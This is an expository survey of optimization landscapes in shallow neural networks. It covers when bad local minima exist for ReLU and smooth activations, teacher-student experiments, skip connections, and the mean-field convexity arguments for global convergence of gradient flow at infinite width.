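Kim and colleagues also describe how the set of global minima changes with width. At width m* the set consists of finitely many isolated points. At width m* + 1 some global minima form continuous families, and by width n + 1 at the latest the whole set is connected. This result does not rule out bad local minima, because it covers only global ones.

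None of these results shows that gradient descent on the original weights finds the solution of the convex programme. An example that Wang and colleagues plot makes the difference clear. It has one ReLU neuron, one example with input 1 and target 1, and the loss

L(u, v) = (1 − max(u, 0)v)² + ½(u² + v²).

The convex programme minimises (1 − p + q)² + p + q over non-negative p and q. Its solution is p = 1/2 and q = 0, with a loss of 0.75. The corresponding network has u = v = 1/√2.

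Setting the derivatives to zero shows that this network is the only local minimum of L, so there are no bad ones. But when u is negative, the neuron is inactive and the loss is 1 + ½(u² + v²). From every start with u < 0, which is half the plane, gradient flow shrinks both weights towards zero without u ever becoming positive, and the loss approaches 1 instead of 0.75. The origin is not a local minimum, since u = v = t gives a loss of 1 − t² + t⁴, which is below 1 for small nonzero t. Lee and colleagues' theorem on avoiding strict saddles does not apply, because L has no second derivatives at the origin. With m such neurons and a symmetric random start, the probability that all of them begin inactive and training fails in the same way is 2⁻ᵐ.

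## Where do bad local minima return in nonlinear networks?

With ReLU or a similar activation, bad local minima exist for almost every data set. A ReLU neuron is linear while its input stays positive, so a ReLU network can reproduce a linear model. The best linear model is then a local minimum of the training loss, and a bad one whenever the network can reach a lower loss. Networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid can also have bad local minima, at any width. Experiments with artificial targets have measured how often training ends in a bad local minimum.

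### Imitating linear regression

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, prove that networks with one hidden layer can have infinitely many bad local minima with the same loss as ordinary linear regression. They study networks with bias terms and one output, trained with squared error, whose activation has different slopes for positive and negative inputs, as ReLU does. This happens whenever the network has at least two hidden neurons, the training inputs are distinct, and no affine function (a linear function plus a constant) fits the data exactly. Real data sets nearly always meet the last condition.

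Three examples are enough to show the construction. Let the inputs be 0, 1 and 2 and the targets 0, 0 and 1. The function max(0, x − 1) fits them exactly. The best straight line is x/2 − 1/6, and half its sum of squared errors is 1/12. A network with two hidden neurons can compute this line on the examples as

max(0, x/2 + 1) + 0 · max(0, 1) − 7/6.

Both neurons have positive inputs on all three examples, and these inputs stay positive when the weights change slightly. The outputs on the examples therefore still lie on a straight line, and no line has a lower loss than the current one. These weights are a local minimum with a loss of 1/12, although the global minimum is 0.

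For general data, Yun and colleagues find better weights by sorting the examples by the regression's predictions and splitting them into two groups at a threshold. Two neurons with opposite directions can then lower every prediction below the threshold by a small amount and raise every prediction above it by the same amount, or the reverse. If the regression's errors below the threshold do not add up to zero, one of these two changes lowers the loss. If those errors add up to zero for every threshold, the proof needs a more delicate construction.

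The theorem holds even if the two slopes are 1 + ε and 1 for a tiny ε > 0, although linear networks (ε = 0) have no bad local minima. This sudden change is possible because the better weights can grow as ε shrinks. With slopes 1.01 and 1, two neurons can still fit the three examples exactly, but the product of incoming and outgoing weights must be at least 50 in absolute value for at least one neuron. For general ε, this bound is 1/(2ε). If the weights are bounded, the network can improve on linear regression only by an amount that vanishes with ε.

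### Why the best affine function is rarely a global minimum

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, extend the result to any depth. They derive it from the universal approximation theorem, which states that sums of enough neurons can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region if the activation is continuous and not a polynomial.

For a network with one hidden layer, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, evaluated at the best affine function. Since this function does not fit the target, g is not zero. If g were perpendicular to the activations of every neuron, it would be perpendicular to every sum of neurons, and therefore to every continuous function, so it would be zero. Some neuron is therefore not perpendicular to g, and adding a small multiple of it lowers the loss. Two hidden neurons are enough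 to improve on the best affine function, because one can represent that function and the other can supply the correction.

For deeper networks, the theorem requires at least two neurons in every hidden layer. Each activation must be continuous, not a polynomial, and affine with a nonzero slope on some interval, as ReLU, leaky ReLU and ELU are. The network has one output, the target can be any continuous function that is not affine, and the inputs can form a finite data set or a continuum. The loss must be differentiable, with a zero gradient only at an exact fit, and a best affine fit to the target must exist.

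A network with p parameters and d inputs then has a set of bad local minima of dimension at least p − d − 1. The three-example network has seven parameters and one input, and two equations fix the slope and intercept of the line, which leaves five dimensions. If the activation in some layer is constant on an interval, as ReLU is, the network also has a family of bad local minima of dimension at least p − 1, whatever its width. In this family, the layer gives the same output for every input, and the network computes the best constant prediction.

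The choice of loss also matters. Yun and colleagues cite a theorem by Laurent and von Brecht showing that leaky ReLU networks with one hidden layer and hinge loss have no bad local minima if a linear model can separate the classes.

### A flat minimum with a way down

A network with at least as many hidden neurons as training examples has no spurious valleys, but it can still have all of these bad local minima, because they are flat. In the three-example network, the second neuron's outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weight and bias can follow the path (t, 1 − 2t) as t grows from 0 to 1 without changing the loss. Until t reaches 1/2, the neuron is active on all three examples, and the weights remain a local minimum. Once t passes 1/2, the neuron is inactive on the first example, and raising its outgoing weight lowers the loss. At t = 1 the neuron computes max(0, x − 1), and moving the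 last layer's weights in a straight line to the exact fit steadily lowers the loss to zero.

Gradient descent does not follow this route, even if it starts slightly away from the original weights. Near these weights the loss is a polynomial, and gradient flow that starts close enough to a local minimum of a polynomial stays close to it. The loss therefore tends to 1/12 from every starting point in a region of positive volume.

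### Smooth activations

The sigmoid has no affine segment, so it needs a different construction. Yun and colleagues use a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and the following three examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |

They prove that, for several common activations including sigmoid and tanh, the network can fit these three examples exactly but also has a local minimum where it outputs 1/3 on all of them.

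Convexity gives a simple proof for the sigmoid. Suppose all incoming weights are zero and all outgoing weights are positive. The hidden biases are negative, where the sigmoid curves upwards, and the output bias is set so that the network outputs 1/3. After any small change to the weights, the output is still a convex function of the input in the region containing the examples. The third input is the midpoint of the other two, so its output is at most the average of theirs. Under this constraint, the lowest possible loss is 1/3, reached when all three outputs are 1/3. The original weights are therefore a local minimum, and the argument works for any number of hidden neurons.

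Ding, Li and Sun (2019) prove much more general results in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, disproving the 1990s claim that wide sigmoid networks have no bad local minima. They had expected to confirm the claim. They proved that networks with a broad class of activations have no bad local minima when trained on one or two examples, but the proof failed for three training examples, which led them to a counterexample.

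The theorems differ in the widths and data they need, where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs:

| Theorem | Activation | Hidden layers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Two different slopes | One, with at least 2 neurons | Distinct inputs, no exact affine fit |
| Christof and Kowalczyk | Affine with nonzero slope on an interval, not a polynomial | Any number, each with at least 2 neurons | Any target that is not affine |
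| Ding and colleagues, first theorem | Nonzero continuous second derivative on an interval | Any number, the last with at least 2 neurons | Almost all inputs with d below order √n, special targets |
| Ding and colleagues, sigmoid theorem | Sigmoid | One, with at least n neurons | d = 1, n ≥ 5, almost all inputs, a set of targets with positive volume |

The set of special targets in the first theorem of Ding and colleagues has zero volume, so a random change to the targets might remove those minima. Their sigmoid theorem rules this out for networks with one hidden layer and one input. They leave the question open for deeper smooth networks with randomly perturbed targets.

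### Students and teachers

To measure how often training ends in a bad local minimum, researchers commonly train one network, the student, to match the outputs of a fixed network, the teacher. In the most common version, each network sums the outputs of ReLU neurons without biases, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the teacher's M weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length one. The loss is the population loss, which is the squared error averaged over the whole Gaussian distribution rather than a sample. A student with at least M neurons can reach zero loss, so every local minimum with a positive loss is bad.

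The affine construction does not work here, because a neuron without a bias is active on exactly half of all Gaussian inputs. The population loss has an explicit formula, though. For two neurons with weights w and w′ at an angle θ, the average product of their activations is

‖w‖‖w′‖(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π).

In 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir used a computer to prove that bad local minima exist when the student and the teacher have the same width, starting at six neurons. They ran gradient descent to find a candidate with positive loss and then bounded the derivatives there. Suppose that the gradient has norm at most ε, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ, and the third derivatives are at most L in size. At distance r from the candidate, the loss is then higher by at least

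λr²/2 − εr − Lr³/6.

If this is positive for some r, the lowest point in the ball of radius r lies in its interior and is therefore a local minimum. When r is small enough, the loss at that minimum is close to the candidate's loss, so it is also positive.

In experiments, gradient descent often stopped at bad local minima when the student and teacher networks had the same width. This was much rarer when the student had one more neuron than the teacher, and it never happened with two more neurons, for students of up to 20 neurons.

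### What an extra neuron changes

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain part of this improvement. They start from a bad local minimum of a student that is no wider than the teacher, and replace one neuron with weights w by two neurons with weights αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1. The function stays the same, but the two weight vectors can now turn in different directions. They prove that splitting at least one of the neurons this way gives a saddle, if the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most M.

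To see how the loss can fall, change the two parts by εu and −εu, where u is perpendicular to w. This raises the output slightly near the kink, the set of inputs where w·x = 0, and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The loss changes by an amount proportional to ε² times the average of

(student output − teacher output)(u·x)²

over the inputs on the kink. It therefore falls if the student's output there is too low on this weighted average.

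Safran and colleagues could not prove that every local minimum meets the condition on the lengths, but every one they found did. They ran gradient descent 500 times for each width from 6 to 100, and another 100 times from very large initial weights. At every bad minimum they found, splitting any neuron produced a saddle. The theorem covers only points that come from splitting a neuron, so a wider student could still have bad local minima that arise in other ways.

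Extra neurons also remove the strong convexity that the loss has around each global minimum when the widths are equal. With even one extra neuron, the loss is not locally convex at any global minimum where all neurons are nonzero, and the PL inequality fails arbitrarily close to each such minimum. If two student neurons share the direction of one teacher neuron, turning them apart by ε changes the output by about ε on a fraction of about ε of the inputs. The loss is then of order ε³, but the squared gradient is at most of order ε⁴.

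### Anti-aligned neurons

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, describe the bad minima that training reaches in this setting. For Gaussian inputs, the population loss depends only on the inner products between the weight vectors. Huang and colleagues derive exact equations for how these products change under gradient flow and solve them numerically from 10,000 random starts. The final losses cluster at a few separate values, each corresponding to a particular number of anti-aligned neurons, which are student neurons that point away from a teacher neuron.

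The remaining neurons compensate for the anti-aligned ones. If a student neuron has weights −v instead of v, its output is wrong by a linear function, because

max(0, −v·x) = max(0, v·x) − v·x.

The other M − 1 student neurons can cancel most of this error by tilting slightly towards v. Each tilted neuron adds a small multiple of v·x on the half of the inputs where it is active, and together they add close to v·x on all inputs. A rough calculation gives a best tilt of about 2/M, which reduces the mean squared error from 1 to about 1/M. Once the others have compensated, starting to turn the anti-aligned neuron round no longer lowers the loss. With more anti-aligned neurons, the others have more error to cancel, and with enough anti-aligned neurons the arrangement becomes unstable.

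With 17 teacher neurons, the runs ended as follows:

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one neuron to the student eliminated the minima with a single anti-aligned neuron, and Huang and colleagues found no such stable solution in their equations. Minima with two or more anti-aligned neurons persisted, and those with four became slightly more common. Adding an inactive neuron to a minimum of the narrower student does not produce these surviving minima, so the theorem of Safran and colleagues does not apply to them. The evidence that they are stable is numerical. For 18 student neurons, almost 19% of the runs are missing from the table, and Huang and colleagues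 also show minima with five and six anti-aligned neurons.

Their paper gives other success rates for what appears to be the same experiment. A second table, which compares training methods, lists 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% for plain gradient descent with 17, 18 and 19 student neurons. A third table gives 57.50% for 18 neurons. Chance cannot explain these gaps, since the standard error with 10,000 starts is at most half a percentage point. Huang and colleagues give no reason, but they may have treated unfinished runs differently, because the third table lists 5.62% of the runs with 18 student neurons as having reached no minimum. This could account for a few points at 18 neurons, but they report no such figure for 19.

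Other results support the higher figure for 19 neurons. When Huang and colleagues trained the outgoing weights as well, 99.48% of the runs succeeded, and Safran and Shamir found no bad minima with two extra neurons. Extra neurons improve the results in all the tables.

The benefit of a single extra neuron shrinks as the teacher grows, as the third table shows:

| Teacher neurons | Success with equal width | Success with one extra neuron |
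|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.09% | 99.74% |
| 12 | 45.12% | 91.42% |
| 16 | 17.44% | 65.47% |
| 19 | 7.38% | 44.24% |

Huang and colleagues also forced the student's weight vectors to stay perpendicular and of equal length. This prevents the aligned neurons from compensating, so these families of bad minima cannot exist. Training still failed from every start with 17 neurons in each network, and the final losses were spread around 0.22 instead of falling at separate values.

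### A skip connection that removes bad minima

The error of an anti-aligned neuron is linear, so a network with a separate linear term could correct it exactly. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* that such a term can remove bad minima that widening the network cannot remove. They add a learned linear function b·x, called a skip connection, to the output of the student network's ReLU neurons, and they also train the outgoing weights.

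The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, no biases, and a teacher whose outgoing weights are positive and whose weight vectors all lie in one plane. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum of the population loss with non-negative outgoing weights has zero loss. Bad local minima with some negative outgoing weights remain possible.

The proof starts from the identity max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, which splits a ReLU network into an even function and a linear one. Gaussian inputs are symmetric about zero, so the two parts contribute separately to the loss:

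L = L_even + ⅛‖Σ sᵢwᵢ − Σ tₖvₖ‖².

Here sᵢ and wᵢ are the outgoing weights and unit directions of the student's neurons, and tₖ and vₖ are those of the teacher's. A skip connection can always reduce the second term to zero, which leaves only L_even. This part of the loss is the same for wᵢ and −wᵢ, so a student neuron is no longer penalized for pointing opposite to a teacher neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues then show that at a bad local minimum of L_even, the lines through the student's and the teacher's directions would have to alternate around the circle. They find a direction of negative curvature in every such arrangement, so none of them can be a local minimum.

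Without the skip connection, a teacher with three neurons is enough for a counterexample. The teacher has two inputs, outgoing weights of 1, and weight vectors at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For every student width of three or more, the population loss has a bad local minimum with positive outgoing weights. This minimum is strict at width three and flat at larger widths.

This minimum survives because one of the student's neurons can be split without creating a descent direction. Along that neuron's kink, the student's output is too high on the weighted average given above, so turning the two parts away from each other raises the loss. Adding a neuron therefore turns a bad minimum into a saddle only if the right neuron is split. Zimmermann and colleagues found many of their arguments with the help of AI and provide proofs of the results in Lean.

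The theorem applies only when the teacher neurons lie in a plane, so it does not cover the 17 perpendicular teacher neurons of Huang and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that this restriction is unnecessary.

A version of this result also holds for finite data. For any radius r, if the training inputs are close enough to Gaussian, then any point with non-negative outgoing weights whose loss is the lowest within distance r has zero loss. Bad local minima could still exist in basins narrower than r.

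### Bad minima that come from finite samples

In another nonsmooth problem, such narrow minima do appear. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, study robust phase retrieval, the task of recovering a vector x* of length one, up to its sign, from the squares of its inner products with random vectors aᵢ. The loss is

F_n(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ |(aᵢ·x)² − (aᵢ·x*)²|.

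This is the absolute-error training loss of a single neuron with a quadratic activation and an outgoing weight of 1. The aᵢ are standard Gaussian vectors, and the measurements contain no noise.

The population loss has no bad local minima. Its critical points are the two solutions ±x*, the origin, and a sphere of saddles perpendicular to x* with radius about 0.44. The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at the origin and at every saddle on the sphere.

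The loss on a finite sample, by contrast, can have bad local minima however large the sample. For any fixed dimension d ≥ 4, Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of a bad local minimum stays above 0.136 as the sample size n grows without limit. The expected number of such minima grows at least in proportion to n^(d/2−1). They are sharp: the loss rises at least linearly with distance from them. The minima in the proof move closer to the sphere of saddles as n increases.

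A one-dimensional example shows how sampling can create them. Let

H_n(t) = −t² + c|t|,

where c is the average of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The population version is −t², which has a maximum at zero. But c is positive with probability 1/2, and the linear term then outweighs the quadratic one near zero and makes it a local minimum. Since c is typically about 1/√n, a larger sample makes the basin narrower and shallower but no less likely. With 10,000 samples, c is typically about 0.01, and the loss starts to fall again about 0.005 away from zero. A smooth loss does not behave this way near a strict saddle, because with enough data the second derivatives of the sample loss are close to those of the population loss, and the negative curvature remains. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that slightly smoothing the absolute value in F_n also gives a sample loss without bad local minima.

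In experiments with d = 4 and between 12 and 64 measurements, more than half of the random problems had a sharp bad minimum. Noisy gradient descent seldom got stuck in these minima when there were enough measurements. With d = 100 and starting points near the sphere of saddles, the recovery rate rose steeply at about four measurements per dimension. The theorem keeps d fixed while n grows, so it does not establish how common these minima are when both are large.

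## How does infinite width make a shallow network's training problem convex?

A shallow ReLU network can have bad local minima at any finite width. In the limit of infinitely many hidden neurons, a probability distribution over neurons can replace the list of weights, and the training loss is convex in that distribution. This convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient descent finds a global minimum, because gradient descent can change the distribution only by moving neurons through weight space. But if the initial neurons cover enough of that space and some technical conditions hold, then whenever gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum.

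### A network as a distribution over neurons

Consider a network that averages its m hidden neurons instead of adding them up:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ vⱼσ(uⱼ·x).

Let w = (u, v) now stand for the weights of a single neuron, and Φ(w) for the function x ↦ vσ(u·x) that it contributes. The network is then the average of Φ(w) over a distribution μ that gives mass 1/m to each neuron. The formula

f = ∫ Φ(w) dμ(w)

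also makes sense when μ has a continuous density, and it then describes an infinitely wide network. The training loss becomes F(μ) = R(∫ Φ dμ), where R is the average error in function space.

The integral is linear in μ, so a mixture (1−t)μ + tν of two distributions gives the same mixture of their functions. Since R is convex, F is convex in μ. The set of functions the network can represent is now convex too, because a mixture of two distributions is another distribution. Reordering the neurons doesn't change μ, so the earlier symmetry argument against convexity no longer applies.

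### Searching over all possible neurons

The idea goes back to *Convex Neural Networks* (Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, 2005). They imagine a hidden layer that contains every possible neuron, so only the output weights need training. With a convex loss and a convex penalty, this problem is convex, but it has infinitely many variables. Penalizing the sum of the absolute output weights makes most of them zero. For the hinge loss, Bengio and colleagues prove that some optimal network has at most n + 1 hidden neurons, where n is the number of training examples.

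They also give an algorithm that builds such a network one neuron at a time. At each step, it finds the neuron whose activations correlate most strongly with the derivatives of the loss at the current outputs, adds it and retrains all the output weights. If no neuron's correlation exceeds the penalty strength λ, the current network is a global minimum. Similar inequalities appeared in the convex programme for ReLU networks with weight decay.

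Finding the next neuron is the hard part. If the activation is the sign function, this means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error, which is NP-hard when the number of inputs can grow. With two inputs, it takes on the order of n³ steps.

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, develops the same idea with signed measures, which can give a neuron positive or negative mass. The size of a function is the smallest total absolute mass that can represent it. When this size is bounded, the training problem has a solution with at most n neurons, but nobody knows in advance which ones. For ReLU, even approximating the best neuron to add within a constant factor is NP-hard. Bach leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could match the statistical guarantees of the convex problem.

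Fixing a distribution of hidden neurons and penalising the squares of the output weights gives an easier convex problem. This is a kernel method, and one can approximate it by sampling neurons at random and training only the last layer. But the method cannot concentrate on the few neurons a problem needs, and it generally cannot represent even the function computed by a single neuron with a finite penalty.

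### Mixing distributions and moving neurons

Ordinary training searches for neurons by adjusting the incoming weights of existing ones. Bengio and colleagues describe such an adjustment as an exchange in the convex problem, where the neuron's output weight is transferred from its old incoming weights to its new ones. The convex problem allows any fraction of the output weight to be transferred directly to any other incoming weights, whereas gradient descent has to move the whole neuron through the incoming weights in between, and the loss may rise along the way.

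The smallest example shows the difference. Let Φ(w) = uv, with one example whose input and target are both 1, so that

F(μ) = ½(f − 1)², where f = ∫ uv dμ.

As before, the loss is zero if all neurons have weights (1, 1) or all have weights (−1, −1). Mixing these two distributions puts half of the neurons at each point, which still gives f = 1 and a loss of zero. Moving every neuron in a straight line from one point to the other takes them all through the origin, where the loss is 1/2.

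The second kind of path is a shortest path in the Wasserstein distance, a geometric distance between distributions (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*). The square of this distance is the smallest average squared distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. These paths are natural for gradient descent because gradient flow on the neurons' weights is steepest descent for this distance. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* that the squared error of a shallow network is convex under mixing but typically not along these shortest paths, so the standard convergence theorems for convex functions do not apply.

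Infinite width alone does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches a global minimum. If infinitely many neurons start with identical weights, they all receive the same gradient, so they stay identical and stop wherever a single neuron would. Likewise, if every ReLU neuron starts inactive on all the training examples, none of them moves. Moving even a small fraction of the mass to an active neuron could lower the loss, but gradient flow cannot make that jump.

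### When is a distribution optimal?

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, show how a good initial distribution avoids this problem. Their main tool is the first variation of the loss, which measures the effect of adding a small mass ε of neurons with weights w:

F(μ + εδ_w) = F(μ) + εF′(μ)(w) + smaller terms,

where δ_w is the distribution concentrated at w. For squared error with the usual factor 1/2,

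F′(μ)(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) vσ(u·xᵢ).

This is the correlation between the network's errors and the outputs of neuron w. A penalty V(w) on each neuron's weights would add V(w) to it.

The first variation also determines how neurons move. After time is rescaled to cancel the factor 1/m, each neuron follows

dw/dt = −∇F′(μ)(w).

All the neurons slide downhill on the same landscape F′(μ), which changes shape as they move.

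If R is convex, μ is a global minimum exactly when F′(μ) is zero at the neurons of μ and is not negative anywhere. Here the total mass may vary, which costs nothing for ReLU-like neurons because rescaling their weights has the same effect as changing their mass. The condition is necessary because if F′(μ)(w) is negative, adding a few neurons at w lowers the loss, and if F′(μ) is positive at some of the network's neurons, removing a little of their mass does. It is sufficient because, for any other distribution ν, convexity gives

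F(ν) ≥ F(μ) + ∫ F′(μ) dν − ∫ F′(μ) dμ ≥ F(μ).

The last integral is zero and the one before it is not negative.

Gradient flow, by contrast, stops as soon as the gradient of F′(μ) is zero at the network's neurons, regardless of the values of F′(μ) elsewhere. In the example with Φ(w) = uv, suppose all the neurons are at the origin. Then f = 0 and F′(μ)(u, v) = −uv. The gradient of −uv is zero at the origin, so no neuron moves. But −uv is negative wherever u and v have the same sign, so the distribution is not optimal.

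For networks with one hidden layer and a positively homogeneous activation, part of the optimality condition holds automatically at any such stopping point. If Φ(tw) = t²Φ(w) for t > 0, and the penalty scales the same way, then w·∇F′(μ)(w) = 2F′(μ)(w), so F′(μ) is zero at any neuron where its gradient is zero. A stopping point is therefore optimal unless F′(μ) is negative in some direction where the network has no neurons.

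The earlier theorem about local minima with an inactive neuron ruled out this case because that neuron could start to grow in any direction. An infinitely wide network doesn't need an inactive neuron because it can have neurons in every direction from the start.

### Why a non-optimal limit is impossible

Chizat and Bach assume that gradient flow converges to some distribution μ∞ and show by contradiction that μ∞ is a global minimum. The argument is simplest when Φ and the penalty scale with the square of the weights, as above.

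If μ∞ is not optimal, F′(μ∞) is negative in some direction. For a small η > 0, let K be the set of directions in which F′(μ∞) is at most −η for a weight vector of length one. The neurons whose directions lie in K form a cone, which is the region of useful neurons.

The proof then shows that neurons cannot leave K. Neurons move downhill on F′(μₜ), where μₜ is their distribution at time t. At the edge of K, the downhill direction of F′(μ∞) points into K. Once μₜ is close enough to μ∞, F′(μₜ) is close to F′(μ∞), so its downhill direction at the edge also points into K, provided that the slope there is bounded away from zero. Chizat and Bach therefore assume that η can be chosen so that F′(μ∞) has no flat points along the edge. Sard's theorem guarantees this if F′(μ∞) is smooth enough.

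**Show that neurons in the cone grow.** In these directions F′(μₜ) stays below −η/2 for weight vectors of length one, so by the scaling identity

d‖w‖²/dt = −2w·∇F′(μₜ)(w) = −4F′(μₜ)(w) ≥ 2η‖w‖².

The length of w therefore grows at least as fast as exp(ηt). If any positive mass of neurons lies in the cone, its contribution to the average of ‖w‖² grows without limit, which contradicts convergence to μ∞.

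**Showing that the cone contains neurons** depends on the starting distribution. If the initial neurons cover a sphere around the origin, so that every direction is represented, the surface they form still surrounds the origin at every finite time, and some of it must lie in the cone. This is because the flow moves nearby neurons to nearby places, so it can stretch and bend the surface but cannot tear it, and neurons that start away from the origin cannot reach the origin in finite time. The surface may collapse as time goes to infinity, but the argument only requires neurons in the cone at one finite time after the distribution has come close to μ∞.

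The example with Φ(w) = uv shows all of this in two dimensions. Each neuron follows

du/dt = (1 − f)v and dv/dt = (1 − f)u.

While f is below 1, the flow stretches distances along the line u = v and shrinks them along the line u = −v. If the neurons start uniformly spread over the unit circle, f starts at 0 and the flow stretches the circle into an ellipse. The flow converges to a global minimum with f = 1, where the ellipse has semi-axes of about 2.06 and 0.49 and still surrounds the origin. If all the neurons start on the line u = −v instead, none ever enters the region where u and v have the same sign, and they all shrink to zero, as a single neuron does.

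For bounded activations such as the sigmoid, the output scales only with the outgoing weight v, so the condition on the initial weights is different. For example, it is enough for all outgoing weights to start at zero and for the incoming weights to cover their whole space. The outgoing weights of neurons in a useful region then grow steadily rather than exponentially.

### What the theorem leaves open

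The theorem assumes that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach do not expect a flow to fail to converge while its weights stay bounded, but they could not rule this out under interesting assumptions. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

The theorem applies to finite networks in the limit of large width. Over any fixed period of training, the neurons of a wide enough network stay close to the infinite-width flow, which researchers call the mean-field limit. If the infinite-width loss approaches the global minimum, it comes within ε/2 of that minimum at some time T. The loss of a wide enough finite network is then within ε of the minimum at time T, and it stays there because it never rises. The theorem does not give the required width, because that width depends on T, which the theorem does not bound.

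Bad local minima can still exist at every finite width. Chizat and Bach note that their loss also has many local minima in the space of distributions. The flow avoids them because it starts from neurons in every direction.

The kink in ReLU makes the gradient discontinuous and leaves the gradient flow undefined, so the theorem uses a different parametrisation. It replaces each incoming weight a by a|a| and fixes each outgoing weight at 1 or −1. The resulting network can represent the same functions as an ordinary ReLU network.

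In experiments, the benefits of infinite width appear at modest widths. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks to match a network with four neurons. Runs with 10 and 100 neurons succeeded, but a run with five failed. In several artificial problems, training needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest solution. Fixing the hidden neurons on a grid and training only the output weights makes the problem convex, but the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Training the hidden neurons too requires far fewer neurons, though the problem is no longer convex in the weights.

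### Growth without homogeneity

Many networks use activations that are neither homogeneous nor bounded. One is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend the argument to such activations. They use only the fact that a neuron's output is linear in its outgoing weights v, which can now be a vector with one entry per output. The first variation then has the form

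F′(μ)(u, v) = g(u)·v,

where the vector g(u) depends on μ and measures how the activations of a neuron with incoming weights u correlate with the errors on each output. Since dv/dt = −g(u),

½ d‖v‖²/dt = −g(u)·v = −F′(μ)(u, v).

The outgoing weights of a neuron therefore grow for as long as F′ is negative at that neuron.

Petit and colleagues call a set of neurons an escape region for a distribution μ if it contains an open set and if, for some η > 0, F′ stays at or below −η along the path of every neuron that starts in the set, as long as the network's distribution stays close to μ. Suppose that every non-optimal distribution has an escape region and that the initial distribution gives positive mass to every open set, as a Gaussian does. If the flow converges in the Wasserstein distance, its limit is a global minimum. If the limit were not a global minimum, a positive mass M of neurons would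 lie in its escape region at some time t₀, and the average of ‖v‖² would be at least 2ηM(t − t₀) at every later time t, which contradicts convergence.

What remains is to show that escape regions exist. A neuron's incoming weights move too, and they might carry it to a place where F′ is no longer negative. Petit and colleagues prevent this in three ways:

| Neurons in the escape region | Activations | Outputs | Inputs |
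|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight above a threshold, g(u) at most −η | Sigmoid, tanh, softsign | One | Continuous density with thin tails |
| Large incoming and outgoing weights of comparable size | GELU, SiLU, Mish, ELU, softplus, logsigmoid | Any number | A density |
| Incoming weights near a stable critical point | Sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, Mish, softplus, logsigmoid | Any number | Any distribution, including a finite data set |

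All three cases also need some moments of the data to be finite.

With one output, the sign of v fixes the direction in which the incoming weights move, so neurons with positive v descend g. The first construction uses this fact and corrects Chizat and Bach's proof for bounded activations. A sigmoid neuron with very large incoming weights barely responds to changes in them, so the slope of g can vanish far from the origin. A tiny change in the distribution could then reverse the direction of motion at the edge of the region. Petit and colleagues add a condition that rules this out and show that it holds in the cases listed in the table.

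With several outputs, the direction of v can turn while u moves. The second construction controls both by using large weights, where GELU is close to ReLU and the homogeneous argument nearly applies. The third keeps u close to an attracting point and follows that point as v turns. It requires that, for every non-optimal distribution, ‖g(u)‖² has a local maximum with strictly negative curvature in every direction. The first two constructions require a level without flat points, as in Chizat and Bach's theorem. The theorems assume these conditions, which are hard to verify for a given task.

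The same framework covers a softmax attention layer with many heads. Each head receives a sequence of vectors x₁, …, xₙ and computes a weighted average of them, with weights proportional to exp(⟨Axₙ, xᵢ⟩) for a matrix A. It then multiplies the average by a second matrix V, and the layer averages the heads' outputs. Each head's output is linear in V, so V corresponds to the outgoing weights and A to the incoming ones. When the vectors have more than one entry, only the construction with a stable critical point applies.

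In practice, A is a product KᵀQ of two trained matrices. Petit and colleagues train A directly, because factoring it adds another source of non-convexity and makes the gradients grow too fast for their assumptions. Their result is for a single layer without the normalisation, residual connections and feed-forward blocks of a full transformer. As before, the result relies on the assumption that the flow converges, and it doesn't include a convergence rate.

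### Rates from added noise

Adding random noise to the neurons' movements removes the need for a special starting distribution and gives a convergence rate. Chizat and Bach report that Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen proved in 2018 that noisy stochastic gradient descent converges to an approximate global minimum, with quantitative bounds. Their proof relies on noise spreading the neurons out rather than on homogeneity.

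Later work calls the infinite-width version mean-field Langevin dynamics. Each neuron follows the gradient of the loss and of a penalty V(w), and it also receives independent Gaussian noise. Noise of variance 2τ per unit of time turns the training into steepest descent on

J(μ) = F(μ) + ∫ V dμ + τ ∫ log μ dμ,

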